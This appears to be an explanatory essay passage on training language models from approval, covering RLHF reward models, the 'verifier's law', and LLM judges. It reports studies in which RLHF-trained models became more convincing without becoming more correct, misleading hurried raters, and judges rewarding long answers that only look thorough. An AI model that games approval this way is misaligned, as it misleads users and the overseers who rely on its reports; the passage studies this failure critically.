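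To train on approval, developers typically ask people which of two outputs they prefer, train a reward model to predict the answers, and use its scores as the reward. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The results of Ying and colleagues suggest that such scores may contain little information about style. Reward models can be right 95 percent of the time on tests where the worse response is unsafe, inaccurate or ignores instructions, but the standard type averaged only 52.7 percent on WritingPreferenceBench. Training on approval may therefore do more to teach a model to avoid mistakes than to write beautifully.

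In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy it is to verify solutions, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls this the *verifier’s law*. He argues that deep learning has managed to optimise virtually anything people can measure, and that anyone who can verify solutions can set up reinforcement learning.

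The law concerns how easy a task is to verify, not whether it is objective. Whether letter A raises more money than letter B is an objective question, but the charity might need to post 73,000 letters to answer it. Whether a particular user likes a joke depends on her taste, but she can report it with one click. If Wei is right, training a model to win clicks should be easier than training it to raise money.

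In some experiments, AI systems already raise more money than professional fundraisers, although no quick check distinguishes a good appeal from a weak one. This makes strict proportionality doubtful, because a model can also learn a skill from human writing. A more serious objection is that people often verify something other than what they care about. The charity could easily train a model to score 5 out of 5 on its rubric for good writing, and this would count as a success under the law even if nobody enjoyed the letters.

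### When approval stands in for being right

Approval is a proxy for correctness whenever the developer wants correct answers but rewards answers that people *think* are correct. Approval and correctness usually go together, since true answers are often more convincing than false ones. But a model can earn the same reward by making a wrong answer more convincing.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues showed that ordinary training can make models mislead people even when developers haven't asked for misleading answers. They trained models with RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was right, and compared those judgments with the known solutions. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting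 wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programming problems.

These questions had right answers, which people with more time could have checked. The training went wrong because it rewarded answers based on the opinions of people in a hurry. The models are now old, but more recent work has found similar problems. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, open-source systems became less accurate when their replies were chosen by a model that predicted which would be most persuasive.

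LLM judges, like human raters, can give high marks to an answer that only looks thorough. Chen and colleagues describe a question about simulating an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules is uncertain. A very long response covered software and general background but spent only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Training a model on Qwen3-Max's scores could therefore reward it for writing more background.

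Developers can also train the judges on human ratings, but this may improve their scores less than it seems to. Mukherjee and colleagues trained judges from three model families on human ratings of medical advice. Before training, the judges' scores were about a third as spread out as the human ratings. Afterwards the spread was about the same, but the average correlation with human ratings had risen only from .08 to .13.
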